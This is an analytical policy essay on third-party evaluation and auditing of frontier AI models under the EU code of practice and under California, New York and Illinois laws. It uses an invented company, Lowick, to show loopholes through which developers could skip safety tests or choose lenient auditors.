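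The company must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's written reasoning, data on its internal workings, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version matters because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a great deal of information about them, which someone who bypassed the safeguards could extract. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass the tests.

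Outside evaluators can't block a release, whereas a notified body can refuse a certificate. The company only has to tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced its decision. Evaluators test the model rather than the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such tests from a review of whether a company follows its own safety framework. Under the code, the company does that review itself, at least once a year after release.

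### The exception for similar models

A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
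3. The company knows of no other difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

Suppose Lowick, an invented AI company, releases Lowick 4 after a full assessment with outside evaluators. A month later it releases Lowick 4 Mini, a smaller and cheaper version that scores lower on every benchmark. Repeating the outside tests would yield little new information, and the exception saves a month.

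Lowick 4.1 is a harder case. It matches Lowick 4 on the benchmarks, but it can work unsupervised for days and use many more software tools. Quick benchmarks might miss this difference, but the third condition should cover it, since more autonomy could plainly make a cyberattack easier. But the condition only covers differences Lowick knows about, and Lowick decides how thoroughly to look for them.

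Small increases could also add up. If Lowick 4 scores 60 on a test of weapons-related biology and each of the next five versions gains two points, the last scores 70. Lowick could call every step minor by comparing each version with the one before. The better reading of the code forbids this, because a reference model must normally have completed the full assessment and an exempted version has skipped part of it. Explicitly requiring comparison with the last model that outsiders tested would remove the ambiguity.

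That sentence would close another gap, because a reference model doesn't need to have had any outside evaluation. It can have gone on sale before the code was published, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Lowick could therefore exempt a new model by comparing it with an old one that nobody has yet assessed under these rules. The gap matters less every month, because the best models are now far ahead of those from early 2025, but it still helps companies exempt cheaper ones.

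If a company concludes that a model is similarly safe for every risk, it also doesn't have to update its report every six months, give outside researchers access after release, or publish a summary. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

### The exception for a failed search

A company may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and promptly notified those it identified, but couldn't appoint a qualified one. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

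Sometimes this exception will be unavoidable. Much of the knowledge needed to test whether a model can help with nuclear weapons is classified, so Lowick might advertise for two months and find nobody who is both qualified and allowed to do the work.

But suppose Lowick opens a call for cyberattack evaluators five weeks before release. The call takes four weeks, which leaves one week for tests that normally need at least four. Two good applicants decline, and Lowick reports that it found nobody. The AI Office could object that the search wasn't early, since the call and the tests together need at least eight weeks, plus time for contracts. It would have a weaker case if Lowick had started on time but offered a fee that no competent firm would accept, because the code doesn't mention fees.

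After a failed search, Lowick must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It might, for example, treat its own test results as a low estimate of what the model can do. But the code doesn't specify how large the allowance should be or require Lowick to postpone the release, so a company that had already decided to launch could describe the uncertainty in a paragraph and release the model on schedule.

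### From the third draft to the final text

The first draft, from November 2024, committed companies to "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, for instance by the AI Office and outside evaluators, The Decoder reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the third draft, from March 2025, made it harder than the second had for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. It welcomed that change but thought the safeguards as a whole had become much weaker since the first draft.

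The table compares the commitment in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with the final text. For the search and the start date, it uses a sample safety framework by METR that appears to paraphrase the third draft.

| Point | Third draft | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders do | "Systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" | "Model evaluations" | Weakened |
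| Exception for safe models | The model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, on three conditions | Clarified |
| Search for an evaluator | "Best efforts" (METR) | Early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, and prompt notification | Strengthened |
| Start date | 2 November 2025 (METR) | No later start date | Slightly strengthened |
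| After release | Companies facilitate "exploratory" outside assessments | Free access for an adequate number of evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe | Clarified |
| Place in the code | A commitment of its own | An appendix on model evaluations | Duty unchanged |

The first change is the most important. Under the third draft, an outside assessor could have examined Lowick's whole argument that a model was safe enough, including its attack scenarios and its estimate of how likely they were. Under the final text, the assessor tests the model and its safeguards, and Lowick alone decides what the results mean for overall risk. This narrower work is easier to specify, and more firms can probably do it.

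The stricter search rule resembles one that Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* during the final round of drafting. Their proposal made outside assessment the default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. The final text gives four weeks as an example rather than a minimum, and keeps the exception for similar models.

### Records, and who sees them

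Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model by the day of release. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, give all relevant test results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe what access outside evaluators had, explain the choice of evaluator, and attach any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A company that used no outside evaluator must justify this. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise.

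If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the company decided to go ahead, but it doesn't have to justify having no outside evaluator. The AI Office might not see that justification until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

The company must keep a detailed description of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. It must also record its main decisions about risk, but the code doesn't specify for how long. Like the rules for high-risk systems, the code doesn't require the company to keep the tested version of the model. The company isn't allowed to store evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, so the evaluator may have the best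 record of an outside test. The code doesn't specify how long evaluators must keep their records.

The public sees much less, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information. As with New York's hiring audits, a reader who finds no mention of an outside evaluator may be unable to tell whether the company was exempt.

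Outside researchers can fill part of this gap after release. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing these researchers and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Companies normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The model is already in use by then, but the researchers can publish bad news that the company would have left out of its summary.

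### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model, order a recall and impose fines. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when the company has provided insufficient information. These powers apply to Meta, which did not sign the code, as well as to signatories.

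Shortly before that date, it was still an open question how independent outside evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have. On 12 June 2026 the AI Office published the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for an online workshop on these questions, planned for 15 July. On 17 July the AI Office discussed safety and copyright with the code's signatories, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The safety discussion covered how information about models' real-world use could support monitoring after release.

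A company that appointed an evaluator before the workshop had to interpret "independent" for itself, and the Commission would find it hard to justify a heavy fine for a reasonable guess. Reports that no qualified evaluator could be found are a more promising place to start enforcement, because the AI Office receives every signatory's report and can compare them. If two companies found a qualified cyberattack evaluator in the spring and a third reported that none existed, the third would need to explain the difference.

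Such comparisons need expert staff. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model for hiring.

### Should outside evaluation be compulsory?

According to the law firm Slaughter and May, industry bodies called the third draft's outside risk assessments "burdensome". Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, argued that a code that requires more than the Act does would put signatories at a disadvantage. The argument has some merit, because a signatory has to pay for outside tests and fit them into its release schedule, while a company that refuses to sign may be able to avoid both. The Commission could reduce the disadvantage by asking non-signatories for equally strong evidence. If it accepts their internal tests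 without much scrutiny, other companies will have less reason to sign.

The companies' more practical objection is that there are too few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Soder and Oueslati respond that a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market, and they want the AI Office to accredit these organisations. I find this persuasive as long as companies that search for an evaluator and can't find one are exempt, so that they don't have to stop work while the market grows.

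Giving outside evaluators access to a model also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The study covered suppliers and contractors in general, so it doesn't measure the risk from outside evaluation, but the theft of an unreleased model could be very serious. Evaluators can do much of their work through a controlled connection or on the company's premises, without taking a copy of the model.

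Soder and Oueslati also point out that the EU requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms. They add that small companies building on a general-purpose model can't demand evidence of its safety, because large developers offer their models on a "take it or leave it" basis. Under the final code, these companies still won't see the evaluator's report unless the evaluator or developer publishes it.

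## Audit clauses removed from California and New York bills

Under the EU code of practice, outsiders test a model, but the company itself reviews whether it follows its own safety framework. Three American state bills would have given that review to an outside auditor. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 with a yearly audit requirement, and the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 after legislators deleted an audit clause. New York's RAISE Act also began with an audit requirement and became law without one. Both states now require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither law requires anyone outside the company to check that they do.

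### SB 1047: a yearly audit from 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. From 1 January 2026, they would also have had to "annually retain a third-party auditor" to check their compliance with the bill.

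The auditor could see unredacted documents. The lead auditor had to sign a report that listed any violations found and assessed the company's internal controls. The company would publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could demand the full one. An auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke these rules could be fined up to $10 million for related violations. However, the company chose and paid its auditor.

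Other parts of the bill gave the auditor specific things to check. The protocol had to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. Developers had to keep test records that would let a third party repeat the tests. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance and describe how they had verified it, including which documents they had read. Signatories of the form for federal software suppliers did not have to describe how they had verified compliance.

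Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and could give the public "a false sense of security". The passages of his veto message that legislators later quoted contain no complaint about audits.

### SB 53: audits from 2030, then none

Newsom then sought advice on regulating frontier models from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's June 2025 report called third-party risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base". Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the report, but the bill did not require audits when an Assembly committee took it up in July.

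The committee added one on 16 July. Its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), contains the full clause. From 1 January 2030, each large developer would "retain an independent third-party auditor" every year to report on two things:

1. Whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its protocol.
2. Where the protocol was too unclear for anyone to tell.

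The auditor would have access to everything the developer had produced to comply with the law, and to any other material the auditor reasonably needed. The auditor would have to employ or hire both a specialist in corporate compliance and a technical expert in AI safety. The developer would keep the report for five years. The Attorney General would receive only a "high-level summary", within 30 days. An auditor who broke the rules could be fined up to $10,000.

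The committee cited New York as a precedent because it understood that the state's legislature had just passed a bill with compulsory audits. The analysis linked to an earlier print of that bill, and the version passed in June no longer required audits.

California's clause lasted about six weeks. The Assembly's appropriations committee released an amended bill on 29 August, and a few days later the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that the audit requirement was gone. The California Assembly's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the floor vote, listed five of the six additions in the July analysis and omitted the audits. Amendments on 5 September cut the bill further. The Assembly passed it by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

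### New York's RAISE Act

Like SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) originally required independent audits of large developers' compliance. Legislators removed the audit requirement before both houses passed the bill in June 2025, but kept other strong provisions. San Francisco Public Press, which compared the two states' bills that autumn, reported that New York's bill allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and let state officials read almost everything a company had redacted from its safety plan.

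Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments that made those changes in March 2026. The amendments brought the law much closer to California's and reduced the maximum fine to $3 million, but did not restore the audit requirement.

### What the two laws require instead

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
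|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, and the company must follow it | Yes, and the company must follow it |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | Yes, except for reasonable statements made in good faith | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Specific protection for safety staff, in addition to general labour law | General labour law only |
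| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | None | None |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The framework duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with a model above the computing threshold and yearly revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also requires them to publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that uses no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

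Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe and justify the redactions, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. According to San Francisco Public Press, the law doesn't give the state power to read the unredacted text. SB 1047 would have given the state that power.

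### Who would notice a skipped test

Suppose an AI company called Lowick promises in its framework to run a two-week trial before each major release. In the trial, 30 volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, so that Lowick can judge whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. When the next launch runs late, a manager replaces the trial with a multiple-choice test. Lowick writes in its published report that it "assessed biological risk under our framework".

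Under SB 1047, the chief technology officer would have had 30 days after the release to sign a statement describing the tests behind it. The officer would have had to ask for the trial results or risk signing a false account. Within about a year, an outside auditor would have compared the protocol with the test records and found no record of the trial. The public could have read the auditor's finding, unless Lowick had grounds to redact it.

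Under the July version of SB 53, no outsider would have had a right to inspect Lowick until 2030. After that, the auditor would probably have found the gap, but the full report would have stayed at Lowick. The Attorney General would have received a summary, which had to present the outcome fairly but might not have mentioned one cancelled trial in a long audit. The public would have had to rely on a yearly state report that left out the companies' names. Staff and the contractor that recruited the volunteers could have told the Attorney General earlier, because this version protected both.

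Under the law that Newsom signed, discovering a skipped test depends mostly on Lowick's own staff. A skipped test is not a reportable incident, because most of the incidents on the list involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The published report gives no trial results, but the law requires only summaries, so the omission proves little. The Attorney General can sue, but someone has to tell the office about the violation first.

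The law does make it easier for staff to report violations. The expert group had warned that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so SB 53 made compliance with the framework a legal duty. An engineer outside the safety team doesn't qualify for the new whistleblower protection, but because a breach is now illegal, an older California law protects employees who report it. The final bill removed contractors from the new protection, so the firm that recruited the volunteers would be taking a greater risk than under the July version.

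The original New York bill would have required a yearly outside audit. The version passed in June 2025 would have let officials read the redacted parts of Lowick's protocol, so they could have learned what the company had promised but not whether it had run the trial. The amended law, like California's, depends mainly on insiders to report a skipped test.

All these versions also depend on how Lowick words its promise. If Lowick promises only "appropriate testing for biological risk" in its framework, it can cancel the trial without clearly breaking that promise. SB 1047 required specific wording, and the July version of SB 53 required auditors to report vague passages. The July bill also required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", but the final law requires them to describe how they "approach" each subject, so a company that fears enforcement now has a reason to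 promise less.

### Who wanted the audits removed, and why

San Francisco Public Press found nobody at the Capitol who would take responsibility for the cuts. Wiener told its reporter on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had asked for what. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing on 11 September, shows that Wiener went through the amendments one by one without mentioning audits. A witness from Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the last round of amendments had come from negotiations with the governor's administration and others.

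The clearest official explanation is in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for that hearing. It lists the deletion of audits first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Their letters in the July analysis concern a version without audits, so their reasons for opposing the audit clause must be inferred from their other complaints and from what critics of AI audits said elsewhere.

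One objection was that the field was not ready. Commenters on the expert group's draft report pointed to a lack of evaluation standards, an immature field of evaluators, and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. The committee accepted that there were few auditors, which is why it chose 2030. It replied that governments should help create a market that serves the public when economic forces don't, and that waiting for a catastrophe would benefit only "bad actors".

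The lack of standards was a weaker objection to the SB 53 clause, because auditors would mainly have checked whether a company had done what it promised. They would still have disagreed about promises that require technical judgement, such as a promise to apply adequate safeguards. The shortage of auditors was also less serious than it sounds. San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that the law covers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), so California would have needed only about five audits a year.

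Opponents also complained about cost. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition warned of "substantial compliance costs", and the Chamber of Progress said the bill's safety protocols would be a heavy burden on start-ups. But the July amendments already exempted companies with revenue below $100 million, and later amendments raised that threshold to $500 million, so by the time the audit requirement was removed, no start-up of ordinary size would have had to pay for an audit.

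Transformer reported that companies were also telling Wiener's office, mostly in private, that SB 53 would make them reveal trade secrets and file needless paperwork. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition compared the required disclosures to a bank putting a plan of its security cameras online. That is a reasonable argument against publishing too much, but it also supports audits, since an auditor can read confidential material and publish only a conclusion. The July clause exempted even the summary from public records requests.

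Supporters often described the clause as one of the expert group's main recommendations, but this was only partly right. The clause would have carried out the group's call for verification, but left out much of what the group wanted from outside assessment. The group wanted outsiders to assess the risks of models because thousands of people could take part, they would bring more varied backgrounds, and they would be independent, which it defined as "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". An auditor hired by Lowick would have a commercial contract with it, and would check Lowick's compliance rather than look for new dangers.

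The sponsors may not have considered audits essential. Their letter of support, written before the committee added the clause, named four of the group's recommendations that the bill put into effect, and compulsory audits were not among them. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, defended the final law as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators decide what to regulate next. The sponsors also had reason to compromise, since Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill a year earlier. Because of that compromise, much of the evidence will come from the companies themselves.

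### OpenAI's request for deemed compliance

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 still contained the audit clause, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code of practice, or when they "enter into a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. Lawyers call it deemed compliance when a rule treats meeting one scheme as meeting another.

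Such a rule is defensible because the EU code is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. The code normally requires outside evaluators and gives the regulator an unredacted report on each model. A company that follows it gains little from preparing similar documents for a second government.

But Transformer called the proposal a "free pass", and Lehane's wording, as Transformer quotes it, refers to signing the code rather than following it. If Lowick signed and then skipped its trial, California would still have had to treat it as compliant with state law. The state would also have had no right to the reports that Lowick sends to Brussels, and the code requires companies to publish much less than SB 53 does. An agreement with a federal agency might require even less, perhaps only early access to new models, with no duty to follow a framework.

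Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who argues for independent audits, called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to present itself as a champion of federal leadership when it had never set out principles for federal regulation. He suspected its real aim was fewer bills. He was guessing at its motives, and OpenAI could want both fewer bills and consistent ones.

California accepted a much narrower version. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance on incident reporting as an alternative to the state's rules, but only if they are at least as strict and aim to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The EU code does not qualify as an alternative.

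### How much California lost

The deleted SB 53 clause had serious weaknesses. It would have delayed audits for more than four years, and because frontier developers replace their best models every few months, many generations of models would have gone unaudited. A large accounting firm could probably have begun auditing much sooner by hiring a few AI specialists. The distant deadline might also have persuaded legislators in other states that California had settled the matter.

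The $10,000 fine for auditors was too small to matter. Suppose Lowick pays its auditor $400,000 a year. An auditor who reports the cancelled trial might lose the contract, while one who leaves it out risks a fine of 2.5 per cent of one year's fee, and only if the Attorney General finds out. Unlike the rules in the Gujarat trial, the clause provided no second check of the auditor's work, and the state would have received only a summary written by the auditor. A well-known firm would also risk its reputation, which could be worth far more than the fine, but again only if someone discovered the omission.

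The clause would still have been useful. Its question about unclear wording would have discouraged vague frameworks, and an auditor with full access would have made it much harder to hide a skipped test. Before 2030, legislators could have raised the fine or moved the date forward, which is easier than passing a new audit duty against the same opposition. Illinois enacted an audit duty in 2026, so the opposition did not succeed everywhere.

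California could also have split the audit clause in two. From 2026, an auditor could have checked whether a developer had run each test it promised and whether its framework was clear enough to check. Questions that need agreed standards, such as whether a safeguard was good enough, could have waited until 2030.

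## Illinois and California: the 2026 laws on AI audits and auditors

Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Two months later, California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires companies to hire one. Both governors also called for federal action. Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

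The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House voted 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's memorandum.

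### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois bill, now called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's SB 53. It requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as one.

Most of section 10 concerns the developer's safety framework. The developer must publish and follow it, explain any material change within 30 days, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to compare the company's public claims with its internal files. The duty to report safety incidents is in section 15, which the audit doesn't cover. An auditor who came across an unreported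 incident could mention it, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to look for one.

Each part of the audit clause makes one kind of evasion harder and leaves another possible:

| Part of the clause | What a developer can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Hire a firm that it partly owns | Hire a firm that badly wants next year's contract |
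| Payment may not depend on the results | Offer a bonus for a clean report | Replace an auditor who writes a critical one |
| Access to all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted ones | Show the auditor only what it has published | Argue that "materials" excludes the model itself and interviews with staff |
| Report must cover compliance, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest | Publish a one-line verdict | Persuade the auditor that a breach is not "material" |
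| Lead auditor signs and certifies the results | Rely on an anonymous report | Hire a careless signatory, whom the Act doesn't punish |
| Developer keeps the full report while a model is deployed, plus five years | Lose the report when an investigation starts | Delete the test records on which the report relied |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | Bury a bad report | Start the audit late, or let it run on |
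| Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Skip the audit for free | Treat the fine as a business cost |

The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor annually but doesn't state which months the audit must cover or when the auditor must finish, so a reluctant developer could easily leave long gaps between audits. Suppose Lowick, the invented developer from the discussion of SB 53, hires its first auditor in January 2028, days after the duty to follow its framework takes effect. It hires the next in December 2029 and argues that it has hired one in each calendar year. Nearly two years would separate the audits, and Lowick might release half a dozen models in between. A requirement that each report cover the previous twelve months, with a fixed date for publication, would have prevented this.

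### How the clause changed in eight days

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first version on 11 May 2026, as the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). On 19 May she filed a second amendment, which strengthened the audit clause in some ways and weakened it in others, and put it into the form that became law.

| Point | 11 May | Enacted text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
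| First audits | 2027 | 2028 | Weakened |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of engaging experts in frontier model safety | Strengthened |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule | No financial interest, no pay tied to results, and disclosure of any other conflicts | Strengthened |
| Limits on the auditor | None stated | The developer may restrict note-taking, copying and removal of materials | Weakened |
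| Faults the report must include | "Any identified instances of noncompliance" | "Material deviations" | Weakened |
| Copy for state officials who ask | Redacted only where federal law requires it | Redacted on the same grounds as the public copy | Weakened |
| Federal substitute | Could replace the incident-reporting rules only, with no audit condition | Could replace the whole Act, but must require equivalent audits | Broader, with a safeguard |

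The second amendment looks like a bargain in which developers accepted rules on who may audit them in exchange for an extra year and more control over what information leaves their premises. The new independence rules are useful, but the Gujarat trial gives reason to doubt they are enough, because the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

### A skipped test under "substantial" compliance

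Lowick promised in its framework to have 30 volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, but replaced this trial with a multiple-choice test. An auditor under the Illinois Act would ask for the trial's results and find none.

The May version would have required the auditor to list the missing trial as an identified instance of non-compliance. Under the enacted version, the auditor assesses whether Lowick has "substantially complied" and has to describe only material deviations. Lowick could point out that it ran 19 of the 20 tests it had promised, and that the multiple-choice test covered the same subject. An auditor who hoped to return next year might accept this and leave the trial out. The report would contain nothing false, because materiality is a matter of judgement.

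The wording has a sensible purpose. A framework may run to a hundred pages, and an auditor who had to report every late form could hide the cancelled trial among 60 trivial faults. But the legislature could have avoided this by requiring a complete list in an annex, with the auditor marking the entries that matter, so that readers could see the full list and disagree with the marking.

If the auditor judges the cancelled trial to be a material deviation, the Act works well. The report must explain the deviation and Lowick's reasons for it, and recommend any applicable improvements. Unless Lowick had redacted the passage, biologists outside the company could then judge whether a multiple-choice test was a fair replacement for the trial.

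The auditor must also assess Lowick's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. If Lowick's head of safety objected to cancelling the trial and a product manager overruled her, that fault in the controls may matter more than the missing trial. A developer would find it hard to prepare for this part of the report by tidying its documents.

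### What the auditor can take away

The Act lets a developer impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The developer may require the auditor to read all documents on site, and may restrict taking notes and copying or keeping documents. The Act sets no limit on these restrictions.

They address real risks. A file on how a model answered questions about pathogens might help somebody make a weapon, and a description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. But an auditor who can't take notes has to compare a long framework with thousands of pages of test logs from memory, and she can't keep evidence for her conclusion. If the Attorney General later asks why she found no record of the volunteer trial, or why she overlooked its absence, Lowick will have the only files. The developer could address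 its security concerns by letting the auditor take notes freely and keeping them on site in a sealed store that only she or a court could open.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure, could further restrict auditors' access. The law firm Cooley suggests that developers review the role of privilege in audits before their first audit. The Act doesn't mention privilege. A company could ask its lawyers to commission the most sensitive risk reviews and then argue that the auditor has no right to read them.

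### What the state and the public see

In Illinois, the public will be able to read a summary and a redacted copy of the full report on the developer's website, whereas the deleted California clause would have sent only a summary to the Attorney General.

State officials, however, will see little more than the public does. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for the report, the developer may redact it on the same grounds. Under the EU code of practice, by contrast, the regulator receives an almost unredacted report and the public sees very little.

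The passage about Lowick's trial might read: "The developer departed from its planned testing of [redacted: public safety]." Lowick must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to say whether the redactions were justified, although she is the only outsider who has read the redacted text. A sentence about this in her report would give officials a reason to press for more information. Under the May version, officials could have asked for a nearly complete copy, so that sentence would have been unnecessary.

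The Attorney General could still sue and try to obtain the text in court if the report or an insider's tip gave grounds for it. Tips are more likely than in California, where the new protection in SB 53 covers only safety staff. Illinois amended its general whistleblower law to ban retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the Act in good faith. The amendment applies to employers generally, so it should protect an audit firm's junior staff as well as Lowick's engineers.

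### Who may audit, and against what

Illinois doesn't license or register AI auditors, and no official approves a developer's choice of auditor. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors use the second phrase for standards on planning, evidence and independence. Those standards will help an auditor decide how many test records to sample, but not whether 30 volunteers are enough for a biology trial.

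Illinois has no list of approved auditors from which a bad one could be removed. The Act's fines apply only to developers, whereas California's SB 1047 would have fined auditors too. An auditor who certifies a false report in Illinois risks a claim for fraud or negligence under other laws, and some loss of reputation if the false report is discovered.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. An honest company would use it to find and repair faults, but a less honest one could try three firms in 2027 and hire the most forgiving in 2028. The Act doesn't require a developer to disclose earlier audits or explain why it changed auditors.

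The auditor mostly checks a company against its own promises. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. As in California, though, the developer need only describe how it "approaches" each one. A vague promise of "appropriate testing" would leave the auditor with little to report. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required auditors to point out passages too unclear to check, but Illinois did not copy that requirement. The ban on misleading statements may catch the worst cases, such as a framework that implies a test exists when it doesn't.

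Lowick can also change its framework. It must publish the modified version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could remove the volunteer trial on a Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the public three weeks later. The auditor would see the dates and have to decide whether Lowick broke its framework or amended it in time.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the fines. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold. The maximum for each later violation is $3 million, so ten breaches could bring fines of up to $28 million if a court counted them separately. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, but Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in other lawsuits. Employers in New York City had a similar reason to keep bad results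 off their websites. Illinois developers can't lawfully do that, so they have a reason to seek mild wording instead.

### When a federal rule can replace the Illinois Act

The Act contains a deemed-compliance clause, which lets a developer satisfy Illinois by satisfying a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The emergency management agency decides which ones qualify. A federal substitute must meet three tests:

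1. Its rules for reporting safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois, although the reports need not go to the state.
2. It aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways.
3. It requires independent third-party audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, under requirements at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois.

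The Illinois provision is much stricter than what OpenAI asked California for in 2025, which was credit for signing the EU code or making an agreement with a federal agency. In Illinois, a developer has to declare which federal rule it will follow, and it counts as compliant only as far as it follows that rule. If it falls short, it has broken the Illinois Act. The state could therefore fine a company for ignoring a federal guidance document that carries no penalty of its own.

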